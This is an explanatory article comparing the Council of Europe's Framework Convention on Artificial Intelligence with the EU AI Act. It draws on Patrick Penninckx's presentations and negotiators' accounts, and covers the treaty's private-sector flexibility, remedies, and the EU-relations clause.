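# Patrick Penninckx on the Council of Europe AI Convention and the EU AI Act

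## Who is Patrick Penninckx, and which two sets of rules does he compare?

Patrick Penninckx is a Belgian international civil servant who spent more than three decades at the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He headed the department responsible for its work on artificial intelligence when, in May 2024, it adopted the first binding international treaty on the subject, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. He publicly compared the treaty with the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU, and called the two complementary.

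### A career in the secretariat

The Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae* for Penninckx, dated August 2020, shows a generalist's career rather than a technology lawyer's. Born in 1959, he studied social and political sciences at Leuven and worked for the International Young Christian Workers before joining the Council of Europe in 1989. He started in youth and sport, later worked in political affairs and personnel, advised the Secretary General, and from 2009 ran the Pompidou Group, which coordinates drug policy. In 2014 he became head of the Information Society Department, which covered media freedom, internet governance, data protection, cybercrime and AI.

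He still used that title in July 2023, in the slides for *The Council of Europe after the Reykjavik Summit* (Penninckx, 2023). By the following spring he was head of the Digital Development and Governance Department. In that role he gave his clearest statement on the AI Act, in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Penninckx, 2024), a slide presentation to an industry audience on 21 May 2024, four days after the treaty's adoption. A second set of slides from the same day, *Council of Europe Digital Partnership* (Penninckx, 2024), describes a partnership of 27 technology companies and associations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Only one slide of about twenty dealt with the AI Act.

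Penninckx no longer holds the post. The Council of Europe's staff chart, *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2024), listed him as head of department on 1 September 2024. The 2025 edition, dated 1 February, lists M. Kloth as head of the renamed department, Digital Governance and Sport, and the 2026 edition, dated 1 June, still lists Kloth. Penninckx turned 65 in October 2024, so retirement is a plausible explanation, though the charts give no reason. His online biography, the Council of Europe's *Patrick Penninckx*, is out of date and still gives his pre-2024 title.

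Government representatives negotiated the treaty in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI). Penninckx belonged to the secretariat, the permanent staff that serves such committees. He did not chair the negotiations and had no vote in them. He was well placed to know the treaty's text and history, but his interpretation is not binding on any state.

The wording of Penninckx's slides may not be his own. A month later, the CAI's co-secretary, Louise Riondel, presented the treaty to another Council of Europe committee. Her slide on the treaty's global character, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Riondel, 2024), matches his almost word for word. The two evidently worked from a shared text, so his presentation is better evidence of the secretariat's standard account than of his personal opinion.

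*Patrick Penninckx* (Penninckx, 2023) is the transcript of Penninckx's keynote at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. He placed AI after data protection and cybercrime among the subjects of Council of Europe conventions, and stressed that the Council develops these conventions with the world beyond Europe in mind. He said the task was to decide "what type of society we want to create".

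### Two organisations with confusingly similar names

People confuse the Council of Europe with the EU so often that the Council of Europe keeps a web page explaining the difference. The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and produced the European Convention on Human Rights, which its court in Strasbourg oversees. The European Council is an EU institution in which representatives of the 27 member states set the EU's general political direction. The Council of the European Union is another EU institution, where national ministers vote on EU laws. The EU's court is in Luxembourg.

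All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, according to the organisation's *Member States*. The Council of Europe's other 19 members include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine.

They also make law differently. An EU regulation takes effect in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. The Council of Europe has no such power. It can draft a treaty and open it for signature, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it, or formally agree to be bound.

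### What the treaty requires

Work on the treaty began with a preparatory committee, which studied whether a legal framework for AI was feasible between 2019 and 2021. The CAI took over in 2022. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) lists the 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states as participants, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Penninckx counts another 68 observers from business, academia and civil society, who could give their views, but governments decided the text.

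The AI Convention is a framework convention, which means it sets general principles and goals and lets each party choose the laws to meet them. The parties are states and the EU, not companies. The main articles on human rights, remedies and risk management in the treaty text (Council of the EU, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2024) require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country can meet those duties by keeping its existing laws if they are already sufficient.

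Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors, while Ukraine opted for other measures.

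Seven principles make up the core:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and personal data protection
- reliability
- safe innovation

Most of them are only a sentence or two long, and some are worded more strongly than others. On dignity, parties "shall" have measures in place. On safe innovation, the treaty only calls on parties to enable, "as appropriate", supervised environments for testing AI systems.

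The provisions on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a public agency refuses someone a benefit largely because of an AI system's score. If the system can significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires measures to ensure that relevant information about it is documented and, where appropriate, given to the person affected. The information must be enough for that person to contest the decision, and there must be an authority to complain to. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and provides that parties should seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. But the duty on remedies is considerably qualified, because it goes only as far as a party's international obligations already require and must fit that party's domestic legal system.

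Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessment must continue throughout a system's life, with documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Penninckx's slides differ slightly from the text. He described an obligation on "relevant AI actors" to carry out assessments, but the article places the duty on the parties, who decide what to require of developers and users. He also described the provision on bans more mildly than the treaty does, mentioning a "possibility" for authorities to introduce them. The treaty requires each party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium where it considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

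The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

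As follow-up, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining the treaty and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, by contrast, puts duties directly on the companies and public bodies that make or use AI systems. The duties are heavier for riskier systems, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

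The Act's highest risk tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, which the Act permits under strict conditions, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency requirements, such as marking AI-generated images as artificial. Most AI falls into the remaining category, minimal risk, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, have a separate chapter with rules that depend on their capabilities.

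The Act splits its duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. For example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the firm that built the tool is the provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the regulation as it now reads. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the rules before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs.

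The newest prohibition, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, shows how the split works. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the rule by marketing a system meant for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly yields such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; the treaty has no penalties of that kind.

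### Where the two stood in December 2026

Penninckx compared the two instruments before either was in operation. His slide called the AI Act "recently adopted", although the regulation is dated 13 June 2024, about three weeks after he spoke. The table follows both instruments from there. It takes the treaty's early dates from his slides, its signatures and ratification from Overheid.nl, and most of the right-hand column from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

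| Date | The treaty | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | The CAI agrees the text unanimously | |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts it | |
| 21 May 2024 | Penninckx presents it to technology companies | |
| 1 August 2024 | | Enters into force |
| 5 September 2024 | Opens for signature in Vilnius; ten sign, including the EU, the UK and the US | |
| 2 February 2025 | | First eight prohibitions apply |
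| 2 August 2025 | | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania becomes the 21st signatory | |
| 27 July 2026 | | Amendments delaying the high-risk rules enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | | Most remaining rules apply, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | | Ninth prohibition applies; older generative systems must mark their output |

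The treaty is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, and in late October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe states, five are countries from elsewhere (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the last is the EU itself. No EU member state is listed under its own name.

In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrongly announced that the treaty would enter into force that November, after ratification by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The Dutch database has signatures but no ratifications for the United Kingdom and Norway, and it does not list France.

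The AI Act is in force, but a large part of it does not yet apply. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also records. According to the amending regulation, the delays are due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The standards matter to companies because a system that conforms to them counts as complying with the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of the update, they had published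 one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

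## What does Penninckx mean by complementary, and is the treaty's approach distinct?

Penninckx used "complementary" to describe two relationships. He expected the treaty to complement existing human rights law by filling its gaps. When he called the treaty complementary to the AI Act, he mostly meant that the two differ in legal form, since EU law applies directly inside member states while the treaty is an agreement between governments. He was right about legal form, but the evidence is mixed on whether the treaty also takes a different approach to AI.

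### His statements from 2021 to 2024

Penninckx's earliest mention of complementarity is in French speaking notes from November 2021, seven months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In *Présentation des activités du Conseil de l’Europe en matière d’intelligence artificielle*, Penninckx (2021) reported that experts at a recent conference had discussed the differences and "complémentarité" between the Commission's work on AI and the Council of Europe's, but he did not develop the idea. He mainly argued for binding rules of some kind, saying that ethical guidelines depend on goodwill. He pointed to the Council's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, which bans human cloning but has not ended research in the field.

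In his EuroDIG keynote of June 2023, Penninckx stressed that the Council writes its conventions for use beyond Europe, and he wanted people to judge digital technology by its effect on human rights, the rule of law and democracy. He did not mention the AI Act. A month later he travelled to Uruguay to promote the organisation's global instruments, according to the Council of Europe. In September he briefed members of the European Parliament on the draft convention and on cooperation with the EU, but the Council of Europe's news item (2023) lists only his topics.

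At the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto that October, he spoke about virtual worlds. In the machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Benefits and challenges of the immersive realities* (2023), he calls the treaty "a regulation on artificial intelligence, which is a framework convention". The treaty is not a regulation in the EU sense, so his spoken remarks are a poor guide to legal detail. He mainly argued that companies should innovate but democratic societies should set the benchmarks, because nobody can be objective as both "judge and party". He also said the Council had prepared the treaty by collecting the ethical principles and laws that already applied, looking for gaps, and drafting elements to fill them.

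Penninckx (2023) used "complementary" in the same sense in his next set of slides, *Council of Europe AI policies*, from that December. The slides described the treaty as complementary to existing international standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and did not mention the AI Act by name. He wrote that the procedural rights in the draft were "not in fact new rights". They would help people keep the rights they already have, mainly by giving them information that normally only the maker or user of an AI system holds.

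### The contrast of 21 May 2024

Five months later, the AI Act had its own slide, headed "complementarity". Penninckx described the Act as "replacing domestic legislation in the EU Member States with directly applicable EU law". The treaty, by contrast, addressed "intergovernmental cooperation" on how to regulate AI in relation to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The EU AI Act applies directly in a country such as France, which therefore loses most of its freedom to set different rules on the same matters. Canada or Japan can join the treaty without adopting EU law. On this account, the two instruments do not compete, and neither makes the other redundant.

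The contrast is broadly accurate, but both halves need some correction. There was little domestic AI legislation to replace. Mario Hernández Ramos, a constitutional law professor who led Spain's delegation in the treaty negotiations, told a EuroDIG panel in June 2024 that most countries, including his own, had no national law on the subject. "Intergovernmental cooperation" describes only part of the treaty, which also obliges each government to protect people within its own borders. Penninckx's other slides from the same day cover complaints, remedies and risk assessments at some length.

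A bigger limitation is that the same contrast would fit almost any pair of an EU regulation and a Council of Europe convention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies directly, while the Council's data protection treaty, Convention 108, relies on national law, yet the two share many of the same principles. A difference in legal form therefore does not show that the AI convention's approach is distinct.

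A more substantive contrast, which Penninckx does not draw, is between the AI Act as product-safety regulation and the treaty as human rights law. Product-safety regulation lets a product onto the market only if it meets set requirements. The phrase "product safety" does not appear in his 2021 notes, his EuroDIG keynote, or his slides of December 2023 and May 2024. His superior did draw the contrast. In the captions of IGF's *Regulatory challenges of addressing advanced technologies* (2022), the Council of Europe's director for information society (evidently Jan Kleijssen, although the captions spell the name "Yen") says that the AI Act began as an internal-market effort to ensure that products are safe. He says the Council was concerned with safeguards for when governments use AI, or let others use it, in ways that may affect human rights.

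AlgorithmWatch's *Council of Europe treaty on AI*, a statement by a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, links the difference to the ministries involved. Those working on the AI Act dealt mainly with the internal market, while those working on the treaty were responsible for fundamental rights. The group also acknowledged that the two texts overlapped.

### What the negotiators said

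Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the negotiations, drew another distinction. In February 2024 he told the Italian news agency ANSA that the draft treaty, unlike the AI Act, was addressed only to states and not to private actors. This is more useful than Penninckx's formula because it identifies who has to act.

Schneider also likes to compare AI with engines. His slides in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Schneider, 2024) begin with machines that replaced repetitive physical labour and go on to AI, which replaces repetitive cognitive labour. He explained in ITU's *AI Governance Day* that the law regulates drivers and roads and protects the people affected, but does not regulate the engine as such. Penninckx made the same point when he called the treaty "technology neutral". This neutrality separates the treaty from the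 AI Act less than it might seem to. The Act also attaches most of its duties to what a system is for, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk and similar software that ranks songs is not.

Hernández Ramos agreed that the instruments were complementary, but his reason was the treaty's role in protecting democracy. At the EuroDIG panel, he said the AI Act mainly concerned fundamental rights, whereas the Council of Europe had worked on democracy from the start. He argued that the treaty had to address public opinion, elections and representative institutions because AI already influences them. Article 5 does so in broad terms, requiring parties to have measures that "seek to ensure" that AI does not undermine democratic institutions, and others that seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely.

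His colleagues were less sure what that achieves. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, recalled that the negotiators understood human rights well, but that things "fell off fairly quickly" once they asked what upholding democracy meant in law. Schneider said the treaty was much more specific on human rights. The treaty is broader than the AI Act on democracy and the rule of law, but also vaguer. The Act lists both in its first article among the things it protects, and its high-risk category includes AI intended to influence elections or to help judges apply the law.

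Hernández Ramos also claimed that there would have been no treaty without the AI Act, which makes it harder to treat the two instruments as independent. A member of the audience objected that Switzerland and many other countries have no such law. Hernández Ramos replied that some governments would accept only very general principles in the treaty, and that EU states could accept this because the AI Act already gave them detailed protection, including against private companies. Fairchild flatly disagreed. He said that a European body of law was "not interesting to Canada" when it signed an international treaty, and that he had told the Commission so during the talks.

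Hernández Ramos and Fairchild can both be right, because they were answering slightly different questions. Hernández Ramos was explaining why EU governments could agree to a modest text, and Fairchild was denying that a treaty needs an EU law behind it. Fairchild added that "complementarity versus alignment" had come up throughout the negotiations, so Penninckx's slide used a term that the delegations had argued over for two years.

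### A welfare application under each set of rules

In his 2021 notes, Penninckx described how the Dutch tax authorities, relying on a flawed AI system, wrongly accused 26,000 parents of child benefit fraud. Some 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and he listed unemployment, bankruptcy and divorce among the consequences.

Suppose a city buys software that scores welfare applications, and an official refuses a woman's claim largely because of her score. The AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Under the Act, the company that built the software is the provider and the city is the deployer. The table compares an EU city with one in the United Kingdom or Moldova, both of which signed the treaty in Vilnius.

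| | City in an EU country (AI Act) | City in the UK or Moldova (the treaty) |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Must manage risks, check its data, document the system and build in human oversight | Owes nothing under the treaty itself; national law decides |
| City | Must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell applicants about it | Must follow whatever measures the national government adopts |
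| National government | Must appoint authorities to enforce the Act | Must have measures on documentation, complaints, procedural safeguards and risk |
| The applicant | Can ask the city to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, and can complain to the supervising authority | Should get enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to, in the form national law provides |
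| Starting date | 2 December 2027 | When the country has ratified and the treaty is in force |

The EU applicant has the stronger position because she can point to a specific duty and the body that owes it. The AI Act entitles her to an explanation, but she cannot use it to get her money. If the explanation reveals a mistake, she has to challenge the refusal under her country's ordinary administrative law.

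In the United Kingdom, the treaty would bind the government, which could not opt out in this case because the treaty applies in full to public authorities. If the city paid a contractor to run the screening, the treaty would cover that work too. But the applicant could not sue the city for breaching the treaty, since a treaty creates no rights in British courts until Parliament legislates. She would have to rely on data protection law or, if the scoring discriminated against her, on the Human Rights Act. The AI Act might help her indirectly, because a supplier that also sells in the EU has to meet the provider's duties there and may sell the same version in Britain.

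Moldova's case differs in that it is a candidate for EU membership and will have to adopt the AI Act's rules before it joins, so its applicants may eventually have both.

The example supports Penninckx's account of how the Act and the treaty divide the work. The Act assigns duties to particular organisations inside the EU. Elsewhere, the treaty sets a minimum for national law, which no other binding AI treaty does. But the applicant is supposed to receive much the same under either: information about the system, a place to complain and some assessment of the risks.

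### How much of the approach do they share?

The EU has encouraged people to see the treaty as an extension of EU law. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, presented it as the AI Act going global. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), which asked member states to approve the EU's ratification, opens by describing the AI Act as "setting a standard globally". Politicians like to claim credit, so these statements are weak evidence about the treaty's content.

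*Brussels Side-Effect*, a law article written before either text was final, makes the more serious argument that the EU actively tried to shape the treaty along the lines of the AI Act. Its title plays on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become the global norm because companies want access to the EU market. The Act follows EU product-safety law and so, the article argues, gives only limited protection to fundamental rights. If the treaty copied the Act, it would share that weakness as well as lack originality.

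The finished texts have much in common. The treaty uses the definition of an AI system that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised in November 2023, and the AI Act's definition is nearly identical. Both texts rely on assessing risks. Penninckx reported in his 2021 notes that the Council's preparatory committee wanted to sort AI applications into low, medium and high risk, which sounds much like the Act. GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, finds that the treaty "closely aligns" with the EU's regulatory philosophy.

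The AI Act also overlaps with the treaty's concerns, because it covers more than product safety. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring people or predicting crime, mainly threaten fundamental rights. Kleijssen's contrast suits AI built into toys or cars, but it fits these systems rather badly.

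Even so, the treaty lacks the Act's risk tiers, list of banned practices, checks before sale and fines. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, treat the Act as internal-market legislation and the treaty as a fundamental rights treaty on a particular theme. Parona, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, finds "numerous convergences and certain undeniable divergences" and still argues for reading the two as complementary. In Parona's account, both instruments are meant to combine innovation and competitiveness with the protection of rights, so their aims do not distinguish them.

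Some of the differences exist because the EU side lost arguments during the negotiations. Hernández Ramos said that his side had wanted the treaty to include a specific bill of rights for AI but had to give it up because other countries could not have won support for it at home. The treaty is therefore distinct partly because it protects people less than some of its negotiators intended.

### Looser terms for private companies

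The two instruments differ most on private companies. The AI Act binds them directly, while Article 3 of the treaty lets each government decide how to deal with them and change its decision at any time. Its choice must fit the treaty's purpose, so a government cannot do nothing, but the treaty does not define how much is enough.

Critics dislike the treaty's private-sector provision most. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts the treaty's flexible, principles-based design as a strength, but expects the exemption of most private-sector activities to limit its effect. "Exemption" is a little strong, because the clause still requires governments to act. Campaigners have been more critical. The University of Zurich's *AI regulation* summarises a Swiss press article in which the treaty is described as "watered down and US-friendly" and NGOs partly blame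 Schneider.

Wolfgang Benedek, a law professor from Graz, put the objection most sharply at the EuroDIG panel when he asked what a binding treaty adds if a country can leave companies to regulate themselves. Fairchild replied that a partial agreement is better than none, and that the parties could strengthen the treaty later with additional protocols. Schneider wanted to make room for non-European countries because most AI systems come from outside the EU, so a purely European treaty would miss the countries where companies develop them.

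Hernández Ramos said the 27 EU states had "no problems" with the private sector because the AI Act covers it. Schneider thought this too optimistic, because EU countries are struggling to implement many digital laws at once. But if Hernández Ramos is broadly right, the treaty and the Act complement each other best in the countries that need the treaty least. In the EU, the AI Act makes up for the treaty's weakest provision. A country outside the EU has to rely on its own laws for this, and it may not have any.

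Negotiators accepted a more flexible treaty so that more countries would join, but the gain is still small because none of the five signatories from outside Europe has ratified it.

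## How are EU countries kept from facing conflicting obligations?

An EU country's obligations under a treaty could conflict with its obligations under EU law. Suppose a treaty required France to keep a certain kind of hiring software off its market, while the AI Act entitled the software's maker to sell it anywhere in the EU. France could then comply with the treaty only by breaking EU law.

Two rules conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. If EU law only does less than the treaty requires, that is a gap, and the EU could satisfy both by doing more. It is easy to find gaps between the treaty and the AI Act but hard to find conflicts.

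Penninckx's slide on the AI Act compared the legal forms of the Act and the Convention. The provisions that prevent conflicts between the two are in the Convention, so the claim that EU countries need not face conflicting obligations is best attributed to the Council of Europe and the governments that negotiated the Convention, not to him personally.

### How the negotiators avoided a clash

The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Its delegation included staff from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its data protection supervisor, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The legal basis for the EU's role was that the treaty was "likely to affect common rules", according to a memorandum on EU Monitor. The Commission therefore had good reason to want a text that the AI Act, then still a proposal, would satisfy. Eunews reported that when the EU signed, von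 der Leyen described the treaty as "in line with our Artificial Intelligence Act".

Canada had a different aim. Fairchild said his job was to keep the treaty usable by as many states as possible. He compared the treaty to a rule that every country must have a cat that catches mice, whatever the cat's colour or tail length. He recalled that "complementarity versus alignment" came up throughout the talks. According to EuroDIG's machine-made transcript, he said Europe and other regions agreed on 99% and the difficulty lay in the rest. He conceded that the EU could dominate the discussion of substance, since the United States had no AI legislation and Canada was still working on its own. The delegations fell back on points they could all accept, which he called "reductive", though it gave them a common starting point.

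Hernández Ramos (2025), who now chairs the CAI, gives a similar account from a legal perspective in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*. European courts apply human rights to some relations between private parties and ask whether restrictions on rights are proportionate. He writes that the legal systems of several non-European negotiators did not include these ideas. That is an overstatement for Canada and Israel, whose courts routinely use proportionality, but it helps explain why the delegations settled on general principles. They also had to agree by consensus, so a majority could not impose a stricter text.

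The negotiations nearly failed over how to treat private companies. Hernández Ramos recalls that the delegations settled the issue on the evening of the last day, 14 March 2024, while the European Parliament was dealing with the AI Act across the river in Strasbourg. He considers the compromise a good one, partly because the Act could regulate companies better than the treaty.

*The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Parona, 2025) cites research concluding that the Council of Europe influenced the EU more than the EU influenced it. Between 2021 and 2023, the EU added to its draft Act many references to human rights other than privacy and data protection. The two texts became more alike, which made a direct contradiction less likely.

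### General duties and a shared definition

The treaty text, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), rarely specifies how a party must meet an obligation. Article 1 lets each party use "legislative, administrative or other measures". Under Article 6, each party implements the principles in a way that suits its own legal system.

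Article 8 of the Convention, for example, requires adequate transparency, including on identifying AI-generated content. The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output. The EU meets this part of Article 8 by enforcing that rule, without a second law, and Japan could meet it with a quite different rule. Because Article 8 leaves the means open, it can hardly contradict a law that prescribes them, although it may still require more than that law delivers.

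The definition of an AI system matters because if the treaty's were broader than the Act's, the treaty could impose duties on software that the Act does not cover. Article 2 of the treaty and Article 3 of the Act both describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and both give predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. But the Act's definition also requires that the system be designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, and adds that it may adapt after deployment. The treaty mentions these features only in a separate sentence, which states that AI systems vary in both.

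Read strictly, the treaty might cover a system with no autonomy, while the Act would not. The difference is probably unimportant, because it is hard to think of software that works out how to produce its outputs but has no autonomy. The European Commission calls the definitions "fully aligned" because both come from the OECD's, and in substance it is right.

The treaty and the Act share a definition of AI, but their requirements differ in scope. The treaty covers any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, while most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Parona points out that even software used in a high-risk field can be exempt from those duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human decision. Such software might still affect someone's rights. That would be a gap in coverage rather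 than a conflict of obligations, because nothing in the Act requires anyone to violate those rights.

### The EU-relations clause

Under Article 27 of the treaty, parties that are EU members "shall, in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on matters that the treaty covers. But they must still respect the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty applies in full between them and other parties.

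A Dutch regulator might want to see the technical documentation for a Spanish company's scoring software used by a Dutch benefits agency. Even if Spain and the Netherlands had both joined the treaty, their authorities would cooperate under the AI Act. Neither government could insist on using the treaty's arrangements for exchanging information or settling disputes instead.

Now suppose that the software comes from a British company and the United Kingdom has also joined the treaty. The company must still comply with the AI Act when it sells to the Dutch agency, but the Act does not bind the British government. The treaty applies in full between the two governments. They would exchange information under Article 25 and settle any dispute through negotiation, other peaceful means or the Conference of the Parties. If the United Kingdom argued that people in the Netherlands had no effective way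 to complain about AI decisions, the Dutch government could not reply that EU law required nothing more.

The clause also covers non-EU parties to the extent that the same EU rules bind them. This could matter to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have signed the treaty and adopt much of the EU's internal-market law through the European Economic Area.

The words "mutual relations" make the clause narrower than it first appears. As Strzępek (2025) explains in *Convergence or Divergence?*, human rights law mainly concerns what a state owes individuals, not what states owe each other in return. If a Dutch agency refuses a woman a benefit, her dispute is with the Dutch authorities and doesn't involve Spain. The clause sets which rules the two governments use with each other, but it largely leaves open what either owes her.

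For the moment, the clause applies to no one. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the EU should become a party, so no two parties will be EU member states. The treaty's obligations reach member states through EU law, which removes most of the risk of conflicting obligations. In the British example, the United Kingdom's treaty partner would be the EU, not the Netherlands. The clause would become important if member states later joined alongside the EU, a possibility the decision leaves open.

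### Permission to protect people more

Under Article 22, nothing in the treaty limits a party's freedom "to grant a wider measure of protection". The AI Act's ban on social scoring, for example, is allowed even though it goes further than the treaty, which has no list of banned practices.

José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, the two members of the European Parliament who steered the EU's ratification through committee, rely on this article. In the Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026), they describe the treaty as an international baseline and EU law as a higher, more detailed level of protection. They give human oversight as an example. The Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively, while the treaty has no such explicit requirement.

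But Article 22 only settles what the treaty permits. It does not allow a member state to go beyond the AI Act, which is generally based on full harmonisation, meaning national governments usually cannot add their own requirements on the same matters. If the Act gave less protection than the treaty required, a state that had joined the treaty but was not allowed to add more could not obey both.

Parona describes the most plausible case of conflict. Article 16 of the Convention requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. A national authority might then ban a system that the Act classes as high-risk, even though the system meets all of the Act's requirements. The maker would object that EU law allows it to sell a compliant product.

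The treaty does not quite force this clash, because a party that assesses the need for a ban may choose a different measure. Parona also assumed that the member states would ratify the treaty themselves. Since only the EU has done so, the EU now makes the assessment, and it can extend the Act's list of prohibitions, as it did in 2026 when it banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. Parona agrees with Presno Linera and Meuwese that a member state's complaint about a weak standard could lead the EU to improve the Act. But that might take years, and a government that wanted a ban sooner would have no treaty right of its own.

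### Carrying out the treaty through existing EU law

The Council of the European Union decided on 21 April 2026 that the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU ratified the treaty on that basis on 15 May, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU has not written a new law to implement it.

The other laws include the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's non-discrimination directives, the Digital Services Act for online platforms, and rules on political advertising and defective products. Cepeda and Cunha emphasize the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which public authorities and providers of public services must carry out before using certain high-risk systems. They see it as a direct counterpart to the treaty's provisions on risk.

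In its private-sector declaration, the EU chooses the more demanding of the two options in Article 3. It promises to apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the treaty to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU. It will do so through the AI Act and possibly other EU laws.

This promise is substantial because those chapters cover remedies and risk assessment as well as general principles, and they apply beyond high-risk systems. The Act leaves most AI largely unregulated, so the EU can keep it only if its other laws cover the rest.

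In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission calls the treaty "fully consistent and aligned" with the Act's objectives and detailed requirements. It points out that both instruments base their requirements on the level of risk and provide for record-keeping, complaints and supervised testing. Both also require that people know when they are dealing with a machine. For areas that the treaty covers but the Act barely does, such as public debate, the Commission relies on the Digital Services Act and the rules on political advertising.

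This is a good argument that the Act and the treaty don't conflict, but a weaker one that the Act covers everything in the treaty. The Commission also had a reason to stress the overlap, because the EU's claim to join without its member states depended on it. In the legal part of the same document, the Commission says the Act covers the treaty's principles and obligations "to a large extent", which is more cautious than "fully consistent" and probably more accurate.

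### De Conca's objection

Silvia De Conca, who studies EU technology law at VU Amsterdam, argues that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for the job. In *Retroactive Implementation*, she says that product-safety regulation should deal with hazards that technical and procedural measures can address. A laboratory can test whether a toy's battery overheats, but it cannot test in the same way whether facial recognition cameras will discourage people from joining a protest.

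She also objects to the Act's heavy reliance on technical standards, its lack of rights for individuals and its few remedies. She says the Act predates the treaty. Its design does, but the final regulation is dated about four weeks after the treaty's adoption.

The AI Act provides for explanations and complaints, so "absence of rights" is too strong. But as De Conca says in VU Amsterdam's *AI and human rights*, the Act does not regulate compensation for violations of fundamental rights. A person misidentified by police using facial recognition has to rely on national procedures, which vary widely across the EU.

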